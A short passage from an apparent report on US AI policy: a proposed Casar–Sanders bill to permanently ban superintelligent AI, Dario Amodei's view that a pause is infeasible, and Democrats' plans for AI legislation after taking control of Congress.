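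Others want a stricter default. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, while Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. A permanent ban is stricter than even the Statement on Superintelligence, because no evidence of safety would lift it. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have promised to act.
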